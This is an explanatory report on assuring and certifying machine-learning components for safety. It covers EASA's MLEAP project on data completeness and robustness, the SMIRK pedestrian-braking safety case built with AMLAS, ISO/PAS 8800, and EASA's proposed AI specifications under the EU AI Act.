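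Several problems remained unsolved. The data lacked details of lighting and weather, so the team could not fully check whether the data covered the conditions of use. Operators struggled to interpret the network's decisions when situations changed quickly. Monitoring showed drift when the system encountered types of vehicle missing from its data, and there was no structured process for updating the network after approval. The team proposes a new certification if the distribution of the data changes by more than 30 per cent, but a much smaller change could matter if it consisted entirely of vehicles the network cannot recognise.

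The lowest scores were for quality assurance and configuration management, which Dmitriev and colleagues had expected ordinary methods to cover at any assurance level. This shows that a team can concentrate on testing the network and neglect the parts that existing standards already cover well. It does not refute the expectation, because Air Sight was an experimental system.

The overall score, like average accuracy, can hide a poor result in one area. Quality assurance scores below 60, which is "insufficient" on the team's scale, yet good results elsewhere raise the total to "moderate". Even a quality assurance score of zero would leave the total at 64.2, or "limited assurance". DO-178C requires an applicant to meet every applicable objective, so a good noise test cannot make up for missing audits. The profile would be safer if it also set a minimum score for each process.

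Air Sight's low criticality is also based only on how a failure would affect the aircraft and the people in it. Sridhar and colleagues note that the system's output may influence tactical decisions. If the system identified a civilian vehicle as military, the people in it could be in danger, but the assurance level would still be D.

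## The MLEAP project: are the data complete and the models robust?

The Air Sight team could not fully check whether its data covered the conditions of use. Under EASA's guidance, every learned component should have such a check, but in 2024 the guidance offered no settled method for it. EASA had already started a research project, Machine Learning Application Approval (MLEAP), on this and other difficult objectives. The project ran from May 2022 to May 2024 with about €1.5 million from the European Union. According to EASA (2024), it aimed to identify concrete means of compliance for learning assurance.

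Three organisations carried out the MLEAP project. LNE, France's national measurement and testing laboratory, studied how to show that data are complete and representative. Airbus Protect, a risk-management subsidiary of Airbus, studied generalisation, and Numalis, a company that makes formal verification software, studied stability and robustness. EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024) presents their results. It expresses the consortium's opinions and does not commit EASA to them.

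### The three test systems

The consortium tried most methods on small public data sets first, then applied the more promising ones to three aviation systems. One transcribes radio exchanges between controllers and pilots. Another finds dents and lightning damage in photographs of aircraft, to shorten inspections. The third is a set of 45 networks that compress the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance table. The consortium and EASA (2024) presented the results in July 2024.

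| System | Data | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech transcription | About 150 hours of English with French or Chinese accents | At most 10% of words wrong | Excellent on Airbus's own recordings, poor on others |
| Damage detection | 3,659 training images for dents, 28 for lightning strikes | 95% accuracy | 61.9% for dents, 41% for lightning strikes |
| Collision avoidance | A table of 600 million points | 100% agreement with the table | Good, but below 100% |

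The Airbus speech model was trained on recordings from a few French airports, and the consortium suspected overfitting. Testing the model on recordings from other airports revealed the problem. A generalisation bound would not have revealed it, because such a bound assumes that new data come from the same distribution as the training data.

Some gaps in the data were obvious without any special method. The speech recordings contained no emergencies. The damage detector had to work both in hangars and outdoors, but nobody had tagged the photographs by location, so the team could not count how many came from each setting. The test set for lightning strikes contained three photographs.

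The targets were also only loosely connected to safety. The consortium set them by engineering judgement, on the assumption that the rest of the system would handle the errors. For speech, the measure is the word error rate:

WER = (wrong words + missing words + extra words) / words spoken.

If a system had a 10 per cent chance of getting each word wrong, independently of the others, about half of seven-word instructions would contain an error. Real errors cluster, so the share would probably be lower. The word error rate gives a wrong altitude the same weight as a misheard greeting.

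### Dividing the conditions into cells

Suppose a team has 200 photographs for an inspection system and describes each one by place, surface and light. These three conditions divide the operational design domain (ODD) into eight cells.

| | Bright | Dim |
|---|---|---|
| Hangar, dry | 60 | 40 |
| Hangar, wet | 12 | 8 |
| Outdoors, dry | 50 | 18 |
| Outdoors, wet | 12 | 0 |

The simplest test of completeness is to count the photographs in each cell. LNE tried a method that Asudeh and colleagues published in 2019. It searches for the most general combination of conditions that has too few examples. If the team requires at least ten photographs for every combination, the search returns "wet and dim", which has eight, although there are 32 wet photographs and 66 dim ones. This is more informative than a list of two deficient cells. The result depends on the minimum the team chooses. If the team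 requires only five, "wet and dim" passes and the search returns just the empty cell.

LNE had to write its own program for this method. When run on the records of 891 *Titanic* passengers, the program recovered known patterns such as the small number of men who survived. LNE recommends the method mainly for data with few parameters and separate categories. Engineers can apply it to continuous quantities by dividing them into ranges, but the choice of ranges also affects the result.

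The number of cells grows quickly as the ranges become finer. Ten parameters with ten ranges each give 10 billion cells, about a thousand times as many as with five ranges each. Ten photographs in every cell would require 100 billion photographs. Even the 600 million points in the ACAS Xu table could fill at most 6 per cent of the 10 billion cells.

A pairwise check would miss the gap in the small example. The photographs cover all 12 pairs of conditions, including outdoors and wet, outdoors and dim, and wet and dim, but none shows a wet aircraft outdoors in dim light.

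### Comparing the data with operation

To check representativeness, engineers can compare the proportions in the data with those in service using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ),

where pᵢ is the share of condition i in service and qᵢ is its share in the data. D is zero if the shares match. Suppose 30 per cent of inspections involve a wet surface, compared with 16 per cent of the photographs. Then

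D = 0.30 × ln(0.30 / 0.16) + 0.70 × ln(0.70 / 0.84) ≈ 0.06.

Whether 0.06 is acceptable is again a matter of judgement. The calculation also covers only the surface. If the team applied it to all eight cells, D would become infinite as soon as one in-service inspection fell into the empty cell.

The harder problem is finding out how common each condition is in service. An airline's maintenance records might show how often inspections take place outdoors, but probably not how dim the light was. EASA's final report identifies no method that works without such outside information. Some methods instead compare two data sets, such as the training and test sets, but they cannot detect conditions missing from both.

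Completeness and representativeness can also conflict. Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues point out in *MLEAP*, the project's executive summary, that developers have to amplify rare cases for the model to learn them. If the team adds 40 photographs of wet aircraft outdoors in dim light, these make up a sixth of the data, but such images might make up only 3 per cent of those seen in service. Suppose the model is wrong on 20 per cent of these images and 2 per cent of the others. If they also make up a sixth of the test set, the measured error rate is 5 per cent, but the expected rate in service is about 2.5 per cent.

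For testing, a fairly simple solution is to measure the error rate in each cell and weight it by the cell's share in service. This keeps the rare cases in the test without letting them distort the average, although the weighted average depends on the same uncertain shares.

### Projection, entropy and similarity

Because no grid of cells can cover images, LNE also tried methods that summarise the data.

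Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the data vary most and plots every example along the first two or three of them. LNE reasoned that a complete data set should fill the plot evenly, so holes would indicate missing data. But the projection can hide a hole. If the team codes each condition in the photograph example as 0 or 1, the first two components depend little on whether the surface is wet or dry, because photographs of wet aircraft are rare and add little variation. The missing group would land close to the 18 photographs of dry aircraft outdoors in dim light, so its absence would not be visible in the plot.

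PCA can also show gaps that do not matter. LNE applied it to the ACAS Xu table, which should be complete by design, and found clear gaps between lines of points, probably because each input takes only between 5 and 41 distinct values. The first component also contained practically all the variation, which may be due to differences in units, since distance runs up to 60,760 feet and the angles only from −3.14 to 3.14 radians. LNE called its early results inconclusive and listed rescaling among the checks it still had to do. The Airbus Helicopters team later used a version of PCA that depends less on reading a plot, because it sets numerical limits on each component.

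Entropy measures how evenly examples spread over categories:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ.

The entropy H is 3 bits for eight equally full cells. For the 200 photographs it is about 2.5 bits, which shows that the data are uneven. But H would be the same if the empty cell were "hangar, dry, bright", so it does not identify what is missing. It also does not depend on conditions in service, so a perfectly even data set would have the highest possible entropy even if those conditions were very uneven.

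Engineers can also calculate entropy from the pixels of an image. LNE did this for photographs of plants from two teams, one using an ordinary camera and the other a multispectral camera with false colours. The results differed less than LNE expected from such different cameras. The method is easy to apply and gives a quick first look, but it is not a reliable way to detect a change of camera.

Similarity methods count how many examples lie within a chosen distance of a given input. In the photograph example, the distance could be the number of conditions that differ. For a new photograph of a wet aircraft outdoors in dim light, no example matches every condition, but 38 differ in only one. Whether the data represent this photograph depends on what distance the team considers close enough.

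For speech or images, developers usually measure distance between embeddings, the lists of numbers a network produces to summarise each input. LNE tested four kinds of speech embedding and found that none captured the meaning of the words. Two recordings might therefore be close together because the voices are alike, even if the speaker says "climb" in one and "descend" in the other. LNE did not then use the method on the aviation recordings.

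### Which methods worked

LNE reviewed more than 80 methods and selected about 20 for testing. None of the data tests presented in July 2024 used a deliberately created gap, so the results do not show how often a method would detect one. Most of the evidence comes from existing data sets and versions of them enlarged with altered copies.

LNE tried methods that examine the data directly and others that observe how a trained model responds to the data. Neuron coverage records which nodes each image activates. Feature-space measures check, among other things, how clearly the model separates one class from another. Cleanlab, a widely used open-source tool, looks for poor images, duplicates and wrong labels.

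| Method | Where it is useful | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for uncovered combinations | Few parameters with separate categories | Found known patterns in passenger records |
| PCA | Numerical data and some images | Showed gaps in a table that should be complete |
| Entropy | Images and labels | A coarse first check |
| Similarity | Data with a suitable embedding | Not helpful for speech |
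| Neuron coverage | Networks whose internal values engineers can read | No change in trend after the dent data were enlarged |
| Feature-space measures | Sorting inputs into classes | Informative for handwritten digits, mostly not for dents |
| Cleanlab | Mainly sorting inputs into classes | Found suspect labels in digits, and blurred and near-duplicate dent images |

LNE concluded from the neuron coverage result that the model learned nothing from the altered copies. This may be right, but the measure could also be too crude to detect what the model learned. Valentin and colleagues' 2026 runway study took a more informative approach, relating the model's internal activity to recognisable things such as runway edges.

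Even the simple checks can be useful. Cleanlab marked 284 of the 3,659 dent training images as blurred and 143 as near duplicates. It found no exact duplicates, so an applicant who looked only for identical images would have missed all 143. Checking for near duplicates across the training and test sets would help show whether the two sets are independent.

### Finding wrong labels

An applicant can estimate the quality of labels by having two people label the same images independently. The raw rate of agreement can be misleading when one answer is much more common. Suppose two inspectors examine 100 photographs, each marks ten as dented, and they agree on 90. They agree on a dent in only five photographs, and in ten others one of them marked a dent and the other did not. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement by chance:

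κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

They would agree on 82 per cent of the photographs by chance, so κ is (0.90 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.44, which is far less reassuring than 90 per cent agreement. A low κ may mean that one inspector is careless or that the instructions do not define a dent clearly enough. Even when agreement is high, both inspectors may be making the same error.

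Cleanlab finds suspect labels by comparing them with a model's predictions. On 60,000 handwritten digits, using a model with 97 per cent accuracy, it reported 120 labelling errors. The method depends on having a good model. Suppose ten labels in a set of 1,000 images are wrong. With 97 per cent accuracy, a model's predictions differ from about 30 correct labels and most of the ten wrong ones, so roughly a quarter of the mismatches are real labelling errors. The model for the dent images had 75 per cent accuracy. At that level, predictions differ from about 250 correct labels, and only around one mismatch in 25 is a labelling error. Cleanlab reduces false reports by considering the model's confidence, but people still have to examine the suspect images.

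This makes the tool least useful early in a project, when correcting labels would take the least effort. Removing every image on which the model and the label disagree is also risky, because some are correctly labelled but difficult, and the model needs those most.

Robustness analysis, which applicants have to do anyway, can also reveal wrong labels. The consortium measured how much disturbance a model could tolerate on each of a large set of heartbeat recordings. An unusual result led the consortium to a recording with the wrong label.

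### Testing robustness

Besides formal proofs, the consortium considered statistical and empirical methods. Statistical methods measure performance over many perturbed inputs. In empirical methods, people judge how a working system behaves, for example in a field trial.

Numalis used its own formal tool, Saimple, on a network that detects craters in greyscale images from space with more than 95 per cent accuracy. It let every pixel vary at once and used the tool to try to prove that the network's answer would not change. Saimple enclosed the possible results in geometric shapes, either zonotopes or the more flexible polytopes.

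| Permitted change to each pixel | Images proved stable with zonotopes | Images proved stable with polytopes |
|---|---|---|
| ±1 | 1,129 of 1,312 (86%) | 1,212 of 1,312 (92%) |
| ±2 | 72 of 1,312 (5%) | 157 of 1,312 (12%) |

Doubling the disturbance made most of the proofs fail, but a failed proof does not mean that the network would fail. Using polytopes, the consortium proved more than twice as many images stable at ±2, so loose bounds explain at least some of the failures. It left open whether the rest were due to the method or to a real weakness, and proposed searching for inputs that change the network's answer.

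The consortium tested the stability of the damage detector's training by removing part of the data and training again. Accuracy on dents visible in ordinary light stayed steady until three-quarters of the data had been removed. On dents visible only under a lamp, accuracy stayed at about 0.1 until 55 per cent had been removed, so the model was stable but of little use for finding them. Accuracy then rose suddenly, which suggests that some of the training images had been lowering it.

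The consortium then blurred the images and changed their brightness. Performance fell sharply for dents visible in ordinary light and less for those visible under a lamp. The model had detected so few of the second kind in the unaltered images that its performance on them could not fall far, so the smaller drop does not show that it handles them better. Robustness results should therefore give the remaining performance as well as the amount lost.

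Robustness to one disturbance may not carry over to another. The consortium trained a model on small pictures of clothing and added copies rotated by up to 10 degrees. This made the model more stable under small rotations but helped little against random noise, and adding too many copies reduced accuracy. An applicant who needs robustness to fog has to test with fog or a convincing simulation of it.

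Disturbances can also interact. In the speech tests, the consortium compared the overall effect of noise with its effect on different accents. It found that changing the speed of the recordings was not enough to assess robustness. With five noise levels, four accents and three speeds, testing each factor separately takes 12 conditions, but testing every combination takes 60. People may also have to judge whether a transcription with a small mistake is acceptable, which makes the result partly subjective.

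To find difficult inputs, the final report describes a measure called surprise adequacy. One version compares the network's internal activity for a new input with its activity for the training data:

surprise = a / b.

Here a is the distance from the input to the nearest training example of the class the network predicts, and b is the distance from that example to the nearest one of another class. If a is 3 and b is 2, the input is further from its predicted class than the two classes are from each other, so an engineer should look at it. But the measure depends on the features the network has learned to use for similarity. If the network has learned a misleading cue, a dangerous input may still measure as very close to the training examples.

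Galibert and colleagues recommend combining the methods. They judge that only statistical tests are suitable for assessing the stability of training, because the training algorithm is too large for formal analysis. Formal methods give stronger evidence about the trained model, but usually only near individual inputs. Empirical methods are the most practical but give the least confidence, so the group suggests they may suit low-criticality applications.

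### Expert judgement and comparable approvals

LNE concluded that each combination of task and data set needs its own assessment method. According to Galibert and colleagues, all the data methods remain "fuzzy in the information they provide" and require rigorous expert analysis. EASA noted that empirical robustness tests rely on expert judgement and so "remain case by case".

Engineers already use expert judgement in certification to classify failures and review requirements. For conventional software, however, some of the evidence depends little on who collects it. Two people who measure structural coverage with the same tests and a sound tool should get the same figure, but there is no comparable measure for the completeness of data.

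Two applicants could reach different conclusions from the same 200 photographs. The first describes them by place, surface and light, requires at least ten in every cell, and finds a gap. The second leaves out light, has four cells with 100, 20, 68 and 12 photographs, and finds no gap. Both use the same method and threshold, and neither miscalculates. An expert reviewer should ask the second applicant about light, but another reviewer might not. Werner and colleagues' work revealed differing ODDs for collision avoidance, which suggests that this is a realistic problem.

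Experts can also interpret the same result differently. After the damage dataset was enlarged, the PCA plot was denser but covered a smaller area. The consortium took the higher density as a sign of better completeness and the smaller area as a sign of worse representativeness. But it defines completeness as covering the whole ODD, so another expert could reasonably conclude from the smaller area that completeness had got worse.

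A standard that relies on expert judgement can therefore make applicants follow comparable procedures, but it cannot yet ensure that experts reach the same verdict on comparable data. This limitation is easier to accept at levels C and D than at levels A and B.

Authorities could reduce the differences without waiting for better mathematics by requiring applicants to fix the parameters, ranges and thresholds in their plan before anyone sees the results. Two reviewers could also assess the same data separately, with kappa used to measure how well they agree. EASA is considering sharing a few use cases from the project. If some of those data sets had gaps that only EASA knew about, it could test the reviewers as well as the methods. If a review found all 29 of 29 planted gaps, that would give 95 per cent confidence that it detects at least nine in ten gaps of that kind. Accidental gaps may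 be harder to find, because people can plant only the gaps they have thought of.

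## A car's pedestrian braking system: the safety case approach

The MLEAP project left much of the assessment of data to expert judgement. That judgement is easier to check if the expert writes down why the evidence supports the conclusion. In a safety case, developers do this for a whole system or component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, follow common usage and define a safety case as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Companies rarely publish their safety cases. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, published a complete safety case for the learned component of a car's pedestrian braking system, along with the code, the model and 185 GB of image data.

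### What SMIRK does

SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against using it in a real car. It brakes at full power if the car is about to hit a pedestrian:

1. A radar tracks objects ahead, and ordinary software calculates the time to a collision.
2. If that time is under four seconds, a neural network searches the latest camera image for a pedestrian.
3. If it finds one, an autoencoder checks whether that part of the image resembles the training data.
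4. Hand-written rules reject impossible cases, such as a pedestrian in mid-air.
5. If the object passes every check, the car brakes.

The detector is YOLOv5s, an open-source network with about 7.5 million parameters. The autoencoder guards against out-of-distribution inputs by rejecting any image it reconstructs badly. When the team first gave it the whole image, it detected nightfall and heavy fog but barely reacted to a strange object, because the background dominated the reconstruction error. The team now gives it only the area around the detected object. At close range it could not reliably tell a cylinder from a person, so SMIRK doesn't use it for objects less than 10 metres away. Once the autoencoder has rejected an object, SMIRK ignores that object permanently.

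The team deliberately limited the operational design domain (ODD) to a single-lane country road in clear daylight, with the car travelling at up to 70 km/h, no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line.

The team built its three data sets from eight simulated people and five basic shapes, such as cones and cubes. Each person and shape appears in only one set, so the final verification used a businesswoman, a child and a road worker whom the detector had never processed. This separation is stricter than EASA's rule against shared data points. But the 208,884 verification images show only three people and two shapes, so they provide far less independent evidence than that many unrelated images would.

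### Requirements and results

The team identified two hazards. SMIRK might miss a pedestrian, which could be fatal, although the driver can still brake. It might also brake for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking. This can also be fatal, and the driver has no chance to counteract it. The table gives four of the team's six performance requirements, with the results on the verification data.

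| Requirement | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians found within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The figures in the first row are low only because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. SMIRK easily met the other two requirements, on speed and on how accurately it estimates the pedestrian's position.

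Without the guard, the detector made twice as many false detections as allowed. The team had set the detector's confidence threshold to give a false detection rate of 0.1 per cent on the development data, where the only basic shape was a cylinder, and that rate did not hold for new shapes. The guard rejected every basic shape. The 23 remaining false detections were of real pedestrians, but with badly fitting boxes. A detection counts as correct only if the network's box and the true box overlap on at least half the total area they cover. If the true box is 10 pixels wide and 20 high, and the network's box is the same size but 4 pixels to the side, the overlap is 120 pixels out of 280, or 0.43. This counts as a false detection even though braking would be right.

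With the guard, SMIRK does not meet the fourth requirement as the team worded it. In 99 per cent of five-image sequences, no pedestrian may be missed in more than 20 per cent of the images, so at most 1 per cent of sequences may have two or more misses. The measured figure was 2.3 per cent, but in the results Borg and colleagues compare it with a limit of 3 per cent and conclude that SMIRK meets the requirement.

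The guard caused most of these misses. It turned 2,762 correct detections into misses, all within 50 metres of the car, and 92 per cent of them involved the road worker. The road worker's miss rate rose from 0.08 to 3.8 per cent, while the businesswoman's hardly changed. The guard's training images showed only people in casual and business clothes, which probably explains the difference. The overall miss rate of 3.2 per cent is below the limit of 7 per cent, but it doesn't show that most of the guard's misses involved the road worker, and road workers are among the people most likely to be standing on a country road.

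The team also tested the whole system in 25 scenarios with pedestrians and 13 with basic shapes, then repeated them with small random changes. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian, including the road worker, and never for a shape. Two of the original 25 scenarios still ended in a collision. In one, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away and SMIRK barely slowed the car from 16 metres per second. Both count as passes because SMIRK is required to brake, not to avoid the collision.

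The evidence against ghost braking is weak. Even if the 26 runs with shapes were a random sample, they would only rule out, with 95 per cent confidence, a ghost-braking rate above about 11 per cent. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their examples of things other than pedestrians vary very little, because the simulator contains only objects that somebody has put there.

### The six stages of AMLAS

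The team followed AMLAS, a method from the University of York for building a safety case for a component trained by supervised learning. It has six stages:

1. **Scoping.** Developers decide which of the system's safety requirements the learned component has to meet.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these into measurable requirements for performance and robustness.
3. **Data.** They specify what would make the data relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, then collect three data sets and check them.
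4. **Learning.** They train the model, record their choices and test the model internally.
5. **Verification.** People sufficiently independent of the developers test the model on unseen data, prove properties of it, or do both.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers install the model, test the whole system, and arrange to monitor its inputs, outputs and assumptions in service.

Most of this work also appears in EASA's W-shaped process. Unlike that process, AMLAS ends each stage with a written argument, for which Hawkins and colleagues supply a template. The argument breaks a claim into narrower claims until each can be supported directly by evidence, such as a test report. Developers must also state any assumptions the argument relies on without support, and justify their choice of evidence. Although SMIRK's ODD is small, its argument draws on 34 documents, data sets and other items.

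One branch of it, slightly condensed, leads to the fourth requirement in the table:

1. The pedestrian recognition component satisfies its safety requirements within the ODD. This assumes that somebody has defined those requirements correctly.
2. The trained model satisfies them, because it satisfies the more detailed requirements that the team derived from them and reviewed.
3. In particular, the component identifies pedestrians whenever the radar gives less than four seconds to a collision.
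4. It therefore meets each performance requirement, including the 99 per cent limit for five-image sequences.
5. Tests on the verification data show this. The team justifies testing on the grounds that formal methods are less mature for a network this complex.
6. The test result is that 2.3 per cent of sequences had two or more misses.

The branch also depends on supporting claims that the testers were independent, that the verification data are sufficient, and that the test platform represents the one used in operation.

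### What an argument exposes and a list does not

Anyone who follows the branch from step 4 to step 6 can see that the result does not support the claim. An applicant following EASA's objectives would put the requirement and the test result in separate documents. EASA requires tests against each requirement, so a careful reviewer should still find the mismatch, but only by comparing the two documents. Writing an argument makes such a mistake easier to find but does not ensure that anyone finds it, and this one is still in the published paper.

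A reader can also use a safety argument to trace what depends on a weak claim. For example, the claim that the test platform represents SMIRK's operational platform holds only because SMIRK runs only in a simulator. If somebody installed SMIRK in a real car, that claim would fail, and every test result that relies on it would need new support.

The assumption in step 1 is just as important. SMIRK's 93 per cent limit comes from an illustrative example in the AMLAS guidance. The team checked in simulation that the limit was workable but did not derive it from an acceptable accident rate, unlike Pai, who did so for the aircraft sign detector. Hawkins and colleagues leave that derivation to the safety case for the whole vehicle. This is a sensible division of work, but someone who reads only the component's safety case could easily assume that the component is safe because it meets its requirements.

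EASA's list is better than a safety case at preventing omissions. It includes a numerical bound on the generalisation gap and a check that repeated training produces similar models. Borg and colleagues report neither, and their diagrams don't show these omissions, because an argument contains only the claims its writers thought to make. The two approaches work well together, with the list used to check that the argument is complete.

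### Confirmation bias and the replies to it

*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for more rigorous safety cases, calls confirmation bias "a natural concern" because the people writing the case are trying to support the system. Good outside reviewers help, but they usually see the case only occasionally, mostly towards the end.

SMIRK shows how this can happen without bad faith. One claim in its argument is that the component finds pedestrians, and another is that it rejects unfamiliar inputs. The team collected evidence for each, but the structure of the argument did not require anyone to consider whether the second undermines the first, as it does for the road worker.

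The main reply is to search systematically for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might be false or its evidence inadequate. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) lists personal bias as a possible defeater. *Assurance 2.0* also proposes writing a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false. A countercase for SMIRK might begin with the claim that the guard stops the car from braking for people in unfamiliar clothes. The team's own figures would support that claim, and the developers would then have to refute it, change the design or justify the risk.

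This is a good remedy, but it depends on who applies it. A team that overlooked work clothes when choosing its training data may overlook them again when looking for objections, so it would be safer to give the countercase to people who gain something by finding flaws in the argument.

Another reply is to state how much doubt remains. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies these ideas to advanced general-purpose AI, describes doubts about an argument's logic, evidence and context. A reader of SMIRK's safety case might doubt that meeting the six performance requirements makes the system safe, that three simulated people are enough, or that a driver used to automatic braking would still react when the guard rejects a pedestrian.

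Turning such doubts into a number is much harder. Suppose a conclusion needs five claims to be true, and an assessor is 95 per cent sure of each. If the doubts are independent, the assessor can be only 77 per cent sure of the conclusion, and with fifty claims the figure falls to 8 per cent. Assessors rarely have a sound basis for the 95 per cent. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* describes calculating confidence as a research topic and predicts that assessors will often just judge confidence to be "adequate". A list of the remaining doubts is probably more useful to an authority than a calculated percentage.

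### ISO/PAS 8800 and errors in learned components

The car industry now has its own guidance for components like SMIRK's. ISO published *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800) in December 2024. It supplements ISO 26262, which deals with malfunctions, and ISO 21448, which deals with hazards that arise even though the system works as designed. According to ISO, AI has too many uses and changes too quickly for anyone to set detailed requirements that would guarantee an acceptably low risk. Developers instead write an assurance argument for each project.

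ISO/PAS 8800 covers three sources of danger in AI components: output insufficiencies, systematic errors and random hardware errors. Output insufficiencies are much like the wrong outputs that Delseny and colleagues expect even from a well-built model, and systematic errors are like the faults they describe in the learning process. A random hardware error might be a memory fault that changes one of the model's weights.

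ISO provides a causal model for insufficiencies. Developers use it to trace a wrong output back to its sources, then derive safety requirements and ways to reduce the risk. For SMIRK, they might trace the missed road worker to the guard's rejection, and the rejection to a lack of work clothes in the training data. They would then add a data requirement, retrain, and test again.

*Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) compares the standards for automated driving and rates ISO/PAS 8800 the most comprehensive on machine-learning risks, but concludes that even together they do not fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks. ISO/PAS 8800 assumes that someone has already broken the acceptable risk for the vehicle down into testable targets for the AI component. According to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025), nobody has done this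 for cars that drive themselves but may ask a person to take over. AMLAS makes much the same assumption, so neither method shows how to derive a figure like the 93 per cent that SMIRK borrowed.

### Use in products

Published applications are mostly case studies. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a component that estimates a battery's charge. Because the component has no complex sensors, the study needed only ISO 26262 alongside ISO/PAS 8800. It first divided the system between the two. Ordinary software that prepares the inputs stayed under ISO 26262, whereas EASA counts such software as part of the learned component.

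*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to a driving automation feature. Some of the feature's AI safety requirements come from insufficiencies found in operation, so developers can add more after the car is on sale.

Researchers have also tried to extend AMLAS to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) uses a delivery vehicle as its example and finds that the data and learning stages overlap. The reward developers choose in the learning stage influences which situations the vehicle explores, and so what data it learns from. The paper leaves a trial with a physical robot to future work. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) notes that AMLAS does not fully address systems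 that keep learning in service.

The early certificates companies have obtained are for procedures. Automotive World's *Geely Auto awarded first global ISO/PAS 8800:2024 AI safety certification* describes one for the Chinese carmaker's safety processes. In August 2026, TÜV Rheinland (2026) announced its first, for the management processes of a research centre at Dongfeng, another Chinese carmaker. Such a certificate is evidence that a company's processes are sound, but it does not show how often a particular detector misses a child. *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (Cox, 2026) reports the first product certificate, from May 2026. Synopsys supplies chip designs and design tools, so a carmaker would still have to make the safety argument for a complete braking system.

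The document is likely to change. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026, then abandoned two preliminary projects that would have split it into parts. In June, work began on two technical reports, which DIN lists as *Application of ISO PAS 8800 to automotive use cases* and *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety*. Common metrics would make it easier to compare manufacturers' safety arguments.

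ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it. A United Nations working group on AI in vehicles listed it as a reference in April 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation. In July, the group had a proposal before it to reorganise its own draft reference document (GlobalAutoRegs, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

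## Turning guidance into rules: EASA's proposed specifications and the ED-324 standard

ISO/PAS 8800 binds a carmaker only if a regulator or customer requires it. Similarly, aviation applicants have had to meet the objectives in EASA's learning assurance guidance only when EASA writes them into the special conditions for a particular project. In November 2025, EASA proposed its first general specifications for AI. A joint committee of SAE and EUROCAE is writing ED-324, the standard that applicants would probably follow to comply with those specifications. Neither text was final in early December 2026.

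### How the AI Act reaches aircraft

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act came into force on 1 August 2024. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for "high-risk" systems, including risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. Article 108 amends the Basic Regulation, the EU's main aviation safety law, so that rule-makers must take these requirements into account when they write detailed aviation rules on AI safety components. Aircraft makers do not have to meet the requirements directly.

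An applicant's obligations would arise in five steps:

1. The AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems.
2. Article 108 directs the EU to take them into account in aviation rules.
3. EASA writes detailed specifications for trustworthy AI that can apply to any branch of aviation.
4. The rules for each branch, such as aircraft certification or air traffic management, refer to those specifications.
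5. EASA accepts a standard such as ED-324 as one way of meeting them.

By December 2026, the EU had completed only the first two. The fourth may be the largest job. In its terms of reference for the work, EASA lists the regulations it may have to change, which cover pilots' and controllers' licences, air traffic management, ground equipment, drone traffic, aerodromes and information security. It may also have to change all the related certification specifications.

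The instruction to take the requirements "into account" leaves EASA some freedom. Article 15 of the Act allows a high-risk system to keep learning after it goes on sale, as long as the developer limits the risk that biased outputs influence its later inputs. EASA's proposal does not allow this for safety-related systems. The Act and the proposal are closer on data. Article 10 requires data sets to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Learning assurance has much the same requirements but ties them to the operational design domain (ODD), so the applicant can measure the data against that domain.

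The European Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, including a later start for the high-risk requirements, and the EU's legislators took them up in 2026. A delay matters less in aviation than elsewhere, because Article 108 applies to the people who write the rules and sets no compliance date for applicants. It could take some pressure off EASA's timetable, but it does not seem to have changed the legal route, since EASA (2026) still presented Article 108 as the link between the two laws in a September paper for aviation authorities in Asia and the Pacific.

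### The November 2025 proposal

EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 on 10 November 2025. EASA describes it as a set of detailed specifications on AI trustworthiness that responds to Chapter III, Section 2 of the Act. It covers systems that assist people (Level 1) or work cooperatively with them (Level 2). Its general standards address AI assurance, human factors and ethics.

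The specifications do not depend on a particular technology or branch of aviation. They classify a system by how much authority it has, then adjust the assurance requirements to how a failure would affect safety, according to EASA's statements in Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*. EASA has kept two restrictions from its earlier guidance. It initially limits the criticality of AI systems, and it requires any learning to take place offline, with each new version of a model going through a documented change process.

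The requirements for data and for monitoring in service are much the same as in Issue 02 of the concept paper. The biggest change is that every applicant in a branch of aviation would have to meet the specifications once the rules for that branch refer to them, whereas EASA can adapt the objectives of Issue 02 to each project. This makes vague wording a bigger problem. In a single project, EASA and the applicant can agree on what "representative" means for a landing camera, but a general rule has to work for applicants who have never discussed it with EASA, and MLEAP found that each combination of task and data needed its own method of assessment.

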